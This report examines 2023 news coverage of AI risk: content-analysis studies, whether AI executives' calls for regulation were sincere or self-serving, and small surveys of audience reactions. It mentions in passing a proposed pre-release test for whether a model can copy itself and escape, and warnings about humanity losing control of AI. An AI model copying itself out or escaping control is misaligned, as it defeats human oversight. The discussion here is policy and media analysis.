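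About 1.9% of articles mentioned AGI both before and after the launch. This is a rough guide to how often journalists wrote about very advanced AI, because an article could report Hinton's fear of a takeover without using the term. Still, if existential risk had come to dominate these sites, AGI would probably have appeared in a larger share of articles. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement on extinction, so it includes Hinton's departure from Google but nothing from the summer or autumn.

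Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, used a language model to rate the tone of 24,827 English-language articles published between January 2018 and 18 November 2023. The tone was mostly neutral to positive. Business articles were more positive, and articles about regulation and security were neutral to negative.

This seems to support Nielsen, but about 12% of the sample (3,076 items) comes from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and those are almost always positive. Tone is also a poor guide to subject, because a reporter can describe a warning about human extinction in neutral words.

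### How much was about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closest to a direct answer. They gathered English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024, of which they could download 42,853 in full. They used the language model GPT-4o to find those reporting a harmful effect, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. An article could fall into several categories.

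| Kind of risk | All 27 countries | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety (abuse, hate speech) | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | — | — |

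These are shares of the articles that reported some harm, not of all AI coverage. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, just under 3% of everything the researchers downloaded. Even allowing for a lot of error, it was far from getting most of the attention. The environmental figure partly supports critics who say the press neglects power and water use, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the neglect.

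The model made a fair number of errors. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and when they compared their answers with the model's, it scored an average of 0.60 across the categories, where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore reported only the six of their twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases. One of the categories they dropped was the concentration of power, so these figures can't show whether Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, was right when she complained in the Columbia Journalism Review article that the press had lost that story.

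The counts also leave out many articles. The team could download only about a quarter of the articles it had listed, partly because of paywalls, and Ryazanov and colleagues left out the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for the same reason. Many of the technopanic paper's examples come from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Time*, so the counts are weakest for the kind of publication where that paper reports the most alarm.

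The figures are also averages over almost three years. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of AI executives' public statements, describes a recent shift in the wider debate from safety and ethics towards rapid action. If news coverage shifted the same way, existential risk probably had a larger share in mid-2023 than over the whole period, but it would have needed a far larger share to overtake jobs, deception and elections.

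The same team's second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 12,385 articles reporting harms, from six countries over the same period. It used a different classification, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which has no separate category for existential risk. Existential risk belongs under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which appeared in 20% of American articles. Because that category also covers chatbots that don't work well, the 20% is not comparable with the 6.7% for North America and doesn't show that the press was obsessed with runaway machines.

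Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as a ChatGPT whose guardrails were easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. This is consistent with the 27-country figures, where existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

Right- and left-leaning American outlets also covered different kinds of present harm. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of the right-leaning articles and 24.9% of the left-leaning ones. In the right-leaning articles, the victims were often conservatives whom "woke" AI had supposedly treated unfairly, a theme familiar from Fox News. The left-leaning articles' examples included Black people whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition and mortgage applicants whom software had turned down.

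Swedish opinion pieces show a similar pattern. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, three academics read the 74 pieces in its dataset, which runs to 25 October 2023, and judged whether risk was part of each piece's core argument. In most it was not. Concern about risk did grow after ChatGPT, but it was mainly about short-term problems. The paper's introduction says that much media attention had turned to long-term risk since the pause letter, which suggests the researchers had expected to find more of it.

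The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. But Magalhães and Smit think the main message was that AI is inevitable and that nobody knows how it will turn out. Magalhães argues that journalists who present AI as inevitable have served big technology companies' interests, whether their articles are optimistic or alarming.

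The studies differ a good deal in how much of 2023 they include.

| Study | Sample | Part of 2023 covered | Finding on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three American dailies | None | In only a few articles |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 free news sites | January to May | AGI in about 1.9%, before and after ChatGPT |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 articles and press releases | To 18 November | Not measured |
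| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harm | All | 7.2% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting harm | All | No separate category |
| *Setting the AI Agenda* | 74 Swedish opinion pieces | To 25 October | Risk arguments grew, mostly short-term |
| University of Manchester | Three newspapers in three countries | To September | Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate in all three |

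### Why the complaints can both be right

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are wrong if "most of the attention" means most articles. But a small share of a growing total can still mean much more coverage. In the sample of free news sites, AGI stayed at 1.9% of AI articles while the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, so someone who read the news in general would have met the idea almost seven times as often.

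Counting articles also gives a short item on page 20 the same weight as a *Time* cover story, and it leaves out broadcasts such as *60 Minutes*. Existential risk was much more prominent in big interviews than in print. It came up in at least ten of the fourteen well-known interviews that Hinton and five other men gave, though some of those interviews became famous because they contained such warnings. Ordinary television was different, since business channels carried most of the talk about ChatGPT.

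Someone who watched Hinton on Sunday and read a news site for the rest of the week could reasonably have thought that extinction was the main AI story, even if most of the articles were about jobs, cheating and deepfakes. Critics who focus on the most prominent coverage and researchers who count all of it are measuring different things.

Alarm and promotion can also appear in one story. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe a *New York Times* profile of the AI company Anthropic in July 2023. It reported that employees were worrying obsessively about catastrophe, with one prediction of a "20 percent chance of imminent doom", and also reported the company's claim that its training method produces a chatbot that largely polices itself. The *Times* published the profile on the day Anthropic launched a new chatbot, Claude 2. A study that coded for both existential risk and industry-led coverage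 would count the profile under each. Barakat makes a similar point about the *Times* in 2024, arguing that the same narratives exaggerate AI's benefits and dramatise its risks while obscuring the harm it already does.

This also explains how coverage could become more alarmed without becoming more critical. A reporter who accepts a company's word that its product is immensely powerful helps the company, and may well then find the product frightening. The *60 Minutes* report on Google's AI, which had supposedly taught itself Bengali, did both within a couple of minutes. Reporters could easily be too trusting about what the technology can do, as Nielsen complains, and also too ready to believe the worst about where it will lead, as Weiss-Blatt complains.

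### The missing count of interviews

No published study, at least in English, appears to have coded the AI harms discussed in a sample of television or podcast interviews from 2023. The work from Sweden, the Netherlands and Brazil also covers written news.

A few studies come close to answering this question. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, examines Fox News since ChatGPT's release and finds that it presents AI risk mainly as a threat from China, as overreach by "the Left" and as a matter of individual responsibility. Analysing language is a good way to find such patterns, but it doesn't measure how much airtime extinction received. The analysis of Fridman's guests covers only one programme. Rothschild, Watts and colleagues measured which topics American television news covers and the language it uses for them. They studied political bias, but researchers could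 use the same approach for AI.

A count of interviews would first need a fair sample. Researchers could search captions and podcast transcripts for any conversation about AI and draw interviews at random, because starting with famous interviews would overrepresent Hinton. The sample would need to include PBS, the big networks and some channels outside the United States. Researchers would also need to record each interview's length and, where anyone had measured it, its audience.

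Coders would have to measure how long speakers discussed each harm, because recording only which harms came up would miss differences in emphasis. An analysis like that of Allaham and colleagues would give societal and existential risk equal weight in CBS's October interview with Hinton, although he spent about three times as many words on AI takeover as on unemployment.

Coders would also need a category for unexplained danger, since mentions of it grew so much in print. Using only two categories, extinction and present harm, would leave out other positions as well. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a scheme by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues with four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the belief that people should develop AI as fast as they can. For tone, *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) offers an index of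 how far headlines present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people, which a researcher could try on presenters' questions.

An analysis of this coverage would be most useful if it recorded who raised each harm and whether anyone challenged it. Simply counting mentions would classify both Hinton's PBS and CBS interviews as heavy on existential risk, even though Hinton emphasized it himself on PBS and Pelley raised it first on CBS.

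## Were lab executives' calls for regulation reported as sincere or self-serving?

In the spring of 2023 the heads of several AI companies told interviewers and lawmakers that governments should regulate what they were building. From the day of Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May, some people attributed these calls to real worry and others to a desire for rules that would suit the executives. At first, news reports mostly took the executives at their word and left the suspicion to commentators, until *Time* published documents in June. No content analysis appears to have measured whether this coverage treated executives as sincere, so any account of how the reporting changed has to rest on examples.

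### What the executives asked for

Altman asked for regulation in his March interview with Rebecca Jarvis on ABC. ABC News reported that he wanted regulators and society as involved as possible with ChatGPT, and that he was in "regular contact" with officials. He didn't share the fear of machines that plot world domination, because he saw the current model as a tool that "waits for someone to give it an input". He was more worried about other developers who would leave out OpenAI's safety limits, and said that society had only a limited time to work out how to regulate them. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers working on ChatGPT-like*, led with his warning about other developers two days later. That warning also promoted OpenAI as the careful company.

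A month later Sundar Pichai made a similar call on *60 Minutes*, though mostly through Scott Pelley's narration. In the CBS News transcript, Pelley says that Pichai wants regulations for AI in the economy, laws to punish abuse and treaties between nations. Pichai then says that engineers should work with ethicists, philosophers and social scientists, and that these matters are "not for a company to decide". Nobody on the programme asks which regulations he means. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (Prakash, 2023) quotes a more definite remark about deepfakes, that "there has to be regulation".

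Pichai gave a stronger warning in an online extra to the same programme. He told Pelley that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Pelley then said in his narration that this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Pichai may have gone on to say so himself, but his warning seems to describe a broader problem.

Altman made the fullest call for regulation on 16 May, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The hearing suited television. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened it with a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence.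 He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a check on whether it can copy itself and escape.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold should trigger licensing. Altman said that the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but he would rather use dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time.

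Altman was much vaguer about rules that would affect ChatGPT immediately. Senator Dick Durbin reminded him that he had agreed with Kara Swisher on her podcast that AI developers should not have full immunity for harms their products cause. Altman replied that he didn't yet know the right answer on liability. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue under existing law, Altman said that was beyond his area. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit to not training models on songwriters' work without their consent. He agreed that creators deserved control and a share of the benefits, but he didn't make the commitment.

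Human extinction barely came up at the hearing. Blumenthal read out a sentence from years before in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman talked about jobs in reply. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't said what his worst fear was, and doubted it was employment. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

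Two weeks later he signed the 22-word statement on extinction risk. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The statement's brevity helped it become news and let chief executives sign without supporting any particular law.

### Surprise at the hearing

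Durbin called the hearing historic and said he couldn't recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) expressed similar surprise the next day, reporting that industry leaders were "practically begging" for rules, perhaps for the first time in any technological revolution. But Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* said many technology executives had made such calls before. It described this as a smart manoeuvre, because a company that expects regulation may as well look welcoming and help to shape it.

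Quartz was right that tech companies had asked for regulation before. Durbin's remark made a better story but was less accurate. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had published an article calling for new internet rules in 2019, and at the hearing itself, Senator Chris Coons mentioned that industry had been asking Congress to regulate data privacy.

Reporters also wrote that the senators had treated Altman well. In *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, Fung wrote for CNN that Altman had "charmed the socks off Congress", where other technology executives had struggled for years. A report carried by the Deccan Herald contrasted his friendly audience with the treatment of Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. One reason may be that Altman had already met senators privately. According to the transcript, Blumenthal thanked him for doing so, and Cory Booker said that their earlier conversations had made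 him believe in Altman's values.

Much of the reporting repeated Altman's statements with little comment. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* quoted his licensing proposal, and GeekWire listed the safety measures he had described. Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* noted that he had not proposed that companies disclose their training data or stop using copyrighted works. When Blumenthal suggested a label that would show a model's "ingredients", Altman called it a great idea but went on to describe only the publication of test results.

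Speakers at the hearing had already given reasons to suspect the executives of self-interest. When Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses about the perils of a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. He described rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He preferred to let people sue AI companies.

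Marcus believed Altman was sincere but did not want him to choose the rules. He said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him, in a way that didn't come across on television. After the hearing he told TIME that "we can't really have the companies recommending the regulators", and the magazine judged that senators might have been too credulous.

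The easiest exchange for commentators to mock came when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to send recommendations. In WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, from the public radio programme and podcast *On the Media*, the host Brooke Gladstone compared this to asking the fox to guard the henhouse. Her guest, the reporter Will Oremus, wondered whether it still counts as regulatory capture if "they just hand you the keys".

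Only Graham asked Altman directly why he was so willing to have an agency. Altman said that OpenAI had been clear about the upsides and downsides, which doesn't explain why he wanted a licensing agency when IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, had just opposed one. She wanted strict rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

### What *Time* found in Brussels

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) gave reporters documentary evidence for the suspicion that labs' calls for regulation were self-serving. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which placed strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on systems it classed as "high risk". *Time* used freedom of information requests to get European Commission documents about OpenAI's contacts with officials, and reported on them on 20 June.

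Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. A person at the Commission told *Time* that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In a seven-page paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

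OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have put AI in the high-risk class if its text or images could pass for human work. It thought the law's separate requirement that companies label such content was enough. It wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would then check.

The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include the amendment and put lighter duties on what it called foundation models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when politicians offered to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI told *Time* that it had written the paper at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

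The documents establish what OpenAI wanted, but they don't prove that the company caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had also been pressing for a lighter burden. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman appealed to the Senate, so these documents alone can't show that he said one thing in public while the company did another in private that spring. His own public remarks are better evidence. In London, the week after the Senate hearing, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

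Later headlines obscured the order of events. Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI lobbied to weaken EU regulations on AI* (2023) contrasted the lobbying with Altman's recent world tour. By 3 July, Today's General Counsel had published *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down* (2023), which wrongly places the call for regulation before the lobbying.

OpenAI's positions in Washington and Brussels are easier to reconcile than those headlines imply. In both places it wanted light rules for the systems it was already selling, and in Washington it also wanted strict rules for more powerful systems that didn't exist yet. That view is coherent if the real danger lies ahead, though it is also very convenient for a company with a product on the market.

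The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) made a similar comparison for Google, noting that the company had not fully supported the EU's draft Act in 2021. Other coverage of Pichai's *60 Minutes* interview had been divided from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* (2023) reported the interview as a warning, while Fordyce and Murray thought he was trying to "travel the high road" by openly discussing his product's flaws.

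### The charge of capture, and who answered it

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, had made the charge openly two weeks before *Time* published. In his 6 June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he borrowed an old idea about the American ban on alcohol, that Baptists supported it because they thought drink was wicked and bootleggers because it made smuggling profitable. He compared chief executives who wanted AI regulation to the bootleggers, arguing that they would gain if the government protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and freely available models. He made his case against AI fears on Lex Fridman's podcast later that month.

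In late October, days before the British summit at Bletchley Park, Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. Ng co-founded Google's main AI research team. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic by name of attempting regulatory capture.

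These critics had financial interests too. Andreessen and Ng both backed start-ups, and LeCun's employer gave away its models, so strict licensing could have hurt all three. Their interests don't make their arguments wrong, just as Altman's job doesn't make his wrong. But a report that mentions only one side's financial interests gives its audience a poor understanding of the dispute.

CNBC put LeCun's accusation to Hassabis in a television interview that week. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He argued that it was important to discuss the risks of very advanced systems before they arrived. His answer about timing was reasonable, but viewers couldn't tell from it which rules he would accept.

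Altman had answered the charge two days after the Senate hearing, writing on Twitter that regulatory capture was bad and that rules should not apply to less capable models. Two days after the *Time* report, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him on stage why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he said. He thought no one person should be trusted in that way, and noted that OpenAI's board could fire him, which it did that November.

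Altman's long interview with Fridman in March came before he had a detailed proposal for anyone to challenge. Chang interviewed him after the Senate hearing, but she asked about his character. It would have been more useful to ask whether he would support a licensing law that applied to GPT-4.

### The case for self-interest and the case for sincerity

The argument that the calls were self-serving starts with the cost of a licence, which requires audits, lawyers and staff to deal with an agency. A company with billions of dollars can pay for these, but a new competitor may not be able to. Altman told senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google, and that rules should spare small companies and independent researchers. Exempting those below a threshold would protect a hobbyist, but the competitor that matters most to OpenAI is one about to cross it. Altman also told Senator Booker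 that having only a few companies at the leading edge had some benefits, because regulators would have fewer to watch.

Warnings about a product's dangers can also advertise it. The Columbia Journalism Review summarised the complaint that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. Emily Bender compared them to villains in *Scooby-Doo*, who shout "Look a monster!" to distract people from their own practices. A company also risks less by discussing a future catastrophe than a present lawsuit. Altman described in detail the tests that a future model should pass, but he had no clear answer when Graham asked about suing OpenAI.

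The argument for sincerity is that Altman and Elon Musk warned about AI before they had chatbots to sell. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later quoted. Musk's warnings also came before he had his own AI company, xAI.

Most other big technology companies didn't join in the warnings. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Bezos said in 2018 that it was overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven that November. These men would have had good reason to issue similar warnings if frightening people were an obvious way to make money from AI.

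This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers, while OpenAI, a young laboratory, needed investors and staff to believe that it was building something enormous. But warnings can also frighten customers and give opponents material, and a senator quoted Altman's 2015 words to him at a hearing.

Altman also opposed a six-month pause that would have favored OpenAI. When Hawley asked about the open letter proposing it, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, but that the letter had the wrong approach, according to the rush transcript, which prints part of his reply under Hawley's name. A pause would have done OpenAI little harm and held back everyone trying to catch up with GPT-4. If Altman had only wanted to protect his lead, he could have supported the pause and looked responsible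 too.

The two explanations are compatible. Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but one person can be both. An executive may honestly believe that powerful AI is dangerous, conclude that a careful company should build it first, and then favour rules that let his company do so. His tone in an interview, or Marcus's impression from sitting beside him, can therefore show that he is sincere, but not that his proposal is good.

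### What happened when rules came close

Motives are hard to observe, but sincere and self-serving executives should behave differently. A frightened executive should accept some imperfect rules that would soon bind his own company, while one who only wants to look responsible will support regulation in general but find fault with each actual bill. Blumenthal described the second pattern at the end of the 2023 hearing, saying that industries often tell Congress they are in favour of rules, "but not those rules". He thought the willingness he saw at the hearing was genuine.

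California's Senate Bill 1047 tested the executives' support for regulation in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold similar to the one Altman had described to Ossoff. It required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire independent auditors, and it allowed the state's attorney general to sue. It didn't create the licensing system Altman had wanted.

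| Company | Its leaders on extinction risk | Position on the California bill, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis signed the statement; Pichai did not | Opposed |
| Meta | Zuckerberg had called takeover fears "more hysterical" | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the statement | Said, after amendments, that benefits probably outweighed costs |
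| xAI | Musk had warned of it for years | Musk supported the bill |

OpenAI said that the federal government should set such rules, not a state. That is a reasonable objection, and Altman had always talked about a federal agency. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in September 2024. The table shows that signing a warning did not reliably predict what a company would do. OpenAI and Google sided with Meta against the bill, although Meta's chief scientist had accused their leaders of being too eager for regulation. It is harder to argue that Anthropic and Musk were bluffing, since the bill would probably have covered their models too.

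If OpenAI objected only to state laws, one would expect it to have kept pressing for strong federal ones. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On 8 May Altman appeared before the Senate for the first time in two years, at a hearing about beating China. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American efforts. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of government approval before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

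Cruz had asked a loaded question, and Altman had already told Welch in 2023 that rules might slow American industry and let China get ahead. But that year Altman had also proposed a system of prior approval, in which an agency would license powerful models, with tests before release. Fortune found the senators largely friendly and deferential, as reporters had in 2023, although Altman was now asking for almost the opposite of what he had requested then.

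Sam Altman may have changed his mind about the danger. Shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, he said in an interview that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, doesn't mention extinction. The change could have been honest, but it happened as OpenAI's commercial prospects improved and governments moved from hearings to bills. His early fear was probably genuine, but he didn't keep asking for binding rules.

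Election spending is further evidence because it commits money to particular outcomes. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state-by-state regulation and had more than $100 million in initial commitments for the 2026 elections. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the largest AI developers. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, so his donations are weaker evidence about the company. Even so, Andreessen, who in 2023 had portrayed executives like Brockman's colleague Altman as bootleggers, was funding the same campaign as Brockman two years later.

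Anthropic, by contrast, supported a narrower California safety law in 2025, and in early 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates in favour of AI safeguards. It faced the same accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The charge is hard to disprove, because a company looks hypocritical if it opposes rules and looks as if it is trying to capture the regulator if it supports them. It would be more informative to ask who pays for a given rule, and how soon.

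By 2026 Altman was describing a different relationship with government. Smillie (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had made many changes during talks with American officials, and that Altman disputed reports of an offer to give the government a 5% stake in the company. In September Altman confirmed to Axios that the Trump administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability.

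Altman said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Companies may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, and the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework. This is more scrutiny than any American model went through in 2023. However, the agency Altman had proposed could have revoked a company's licence, which a voluntary scheme can't do.

Interviewers had also become more willing to ask about motives by late 2025. In 2023, Pelley of *60 Minutes* relayed Pichai's call for regulation in his own narration. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper told Amodei on the same programme that some people considered Anthropic's warnings "safety theater" that was good for business, and asked why anyone should trust him. Amodei replied that people could already check some of the claims, and that others would depend on the future.

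Mike Allen of Axios asked Altman the trust question again on the day OpenAI published a plan for how government should handle AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation headlined its story on his reply *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer*. Like much of the press by then, the conservative outlet assumed from the start that an AI executive with a policy proposal had to explain his motives.

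## What did viewers and listeners take away?

Few studies have measured how seeing an interview about AI risk changes people's views. The closest research from 2023 is two small studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that aims to raise public awareness of existential risk. The Observatory asked participants the same questions before and after showing them real news items, some of which were television interviews. Most other evidence about audiences comes from opinion polls, which record how views changed during the year but not why.

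### Fifty people per clip

Alexia Georgiadis ran the first study in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarises it. She recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer researchers' questions. Each of ten surveys showed 50 of them one video or article. Before and after watching or reading it, participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do it.

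Georgiadis counted participants as more aware of AI risk if they named AI for the first time or moved it up the list. Between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the video or article, with an average of 40%. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos were more effective than articles.

One of the most effective items was a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. A commenter on the summary attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Another, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that after the first 80 seconds the video is mostly an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that a CNBC article that was about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Kraus thought the video worked because Barrat is an excellent speaker. His explanation is a guess based on one clip and fifty people, but it fits what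 journalists say about choosing guests who talk well.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven new items. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued on CNN that AI experiments must pause, and Gary Marcus made a similar case on CNBC. Two items were *Time* articles, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory. The two Fox News items were an article based on Geoffrey Hinton's "not inconceivable" remark to CBS and a video about the White House's response to concerns over AI.

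| Item | Participants whose awareness rose | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk | Rise in mean concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | — | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
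| Fox News video, White House | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Existential Risk Observatory also asked whether AI labs should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, as the March open letter proposed. Its *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that 24% said yes before seeing an item and 39% afterwards. Support for a government ban if the labs didn't act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. After the CNN and CNBC clips, 54% wanted the labs to pause, but both guests had just argued for a pause. The share answering yes fell in a Fox News survey.

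Longer articles and videos tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones, though the difference for videos was slight. Items from trusted outlets also raised awareness more. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time* had some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. The Observatory concluded that warnings work best when they come from a reputable source.

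### How much the clips really did

The studies had no control group that watched something unrelated and answered the same questions twice. Some people in such a group would also have changed their answers, because being asked about extinction makes people think about it and paid survey respondents don't always answer carefully. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 48% was due to the CNN clip.

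The awareness measure adds to the problem because it counts only increases. Someone who moved AI up the list raised the score, but someone who moved it down or dropped it was counted as showing no effect, so random changes of mind can only raise the figure. The mean scores for concern and probability don't have this flaw because decreases lower them.

Participants could also easily tell what the survey was about. They had just seen an item about the dangers of AI, in several cases one in which an expert said it might destroy humanity, and minutes later they had to list things that might destroy humanity. Someone who thought Russell was talking nonsense could still write "AI", because the idea was fresh in their mind or because it seemed to be the answer the researchers wanted. So the result is good evidence that people understood the message but much weaker evidence that they believed it.

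Nobody followed up with the participants a week or a month later. According to Otto's summary, about half of such effects tend to last, but that estimate comes from other research. Viewers of a real broadcast also go on to watch sport, weather and other guests, which may weaken the effect.

Fifty people is also a small group, so 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The gap between CNN's 48% and Fox's 30% is 24 people against 15. Chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in fifteen, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Combining the two Fox groups and comparing them with the other five gives a difference that comfortably clears the threshold, even if the article by Barten and Yampolskiy did no better than the Fox items.

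The Fox items probably raised awareness less, but trust is only one possible reason. Neither Fox item showed an expert setting out the argument on camera. The White House video also raised the mean estimate of extinction risk by about as much as *The Economist* did, which would be surprising if distrust of Fox had limited its effect. Peter Wildeford, commenting on both studies, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Their reaction to Fox is little evidence of how the network's own audience responded to Elon Musk and Tucker Carlson.

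The finding on length rests on a few items that also differ in author, outlet and argument. The Observatory asked for more data before drawing a firm conclusion and listed podcasts among the formats that researchers still had to test. These studies don't show whether the second hour of a conversation adds anything to the first.

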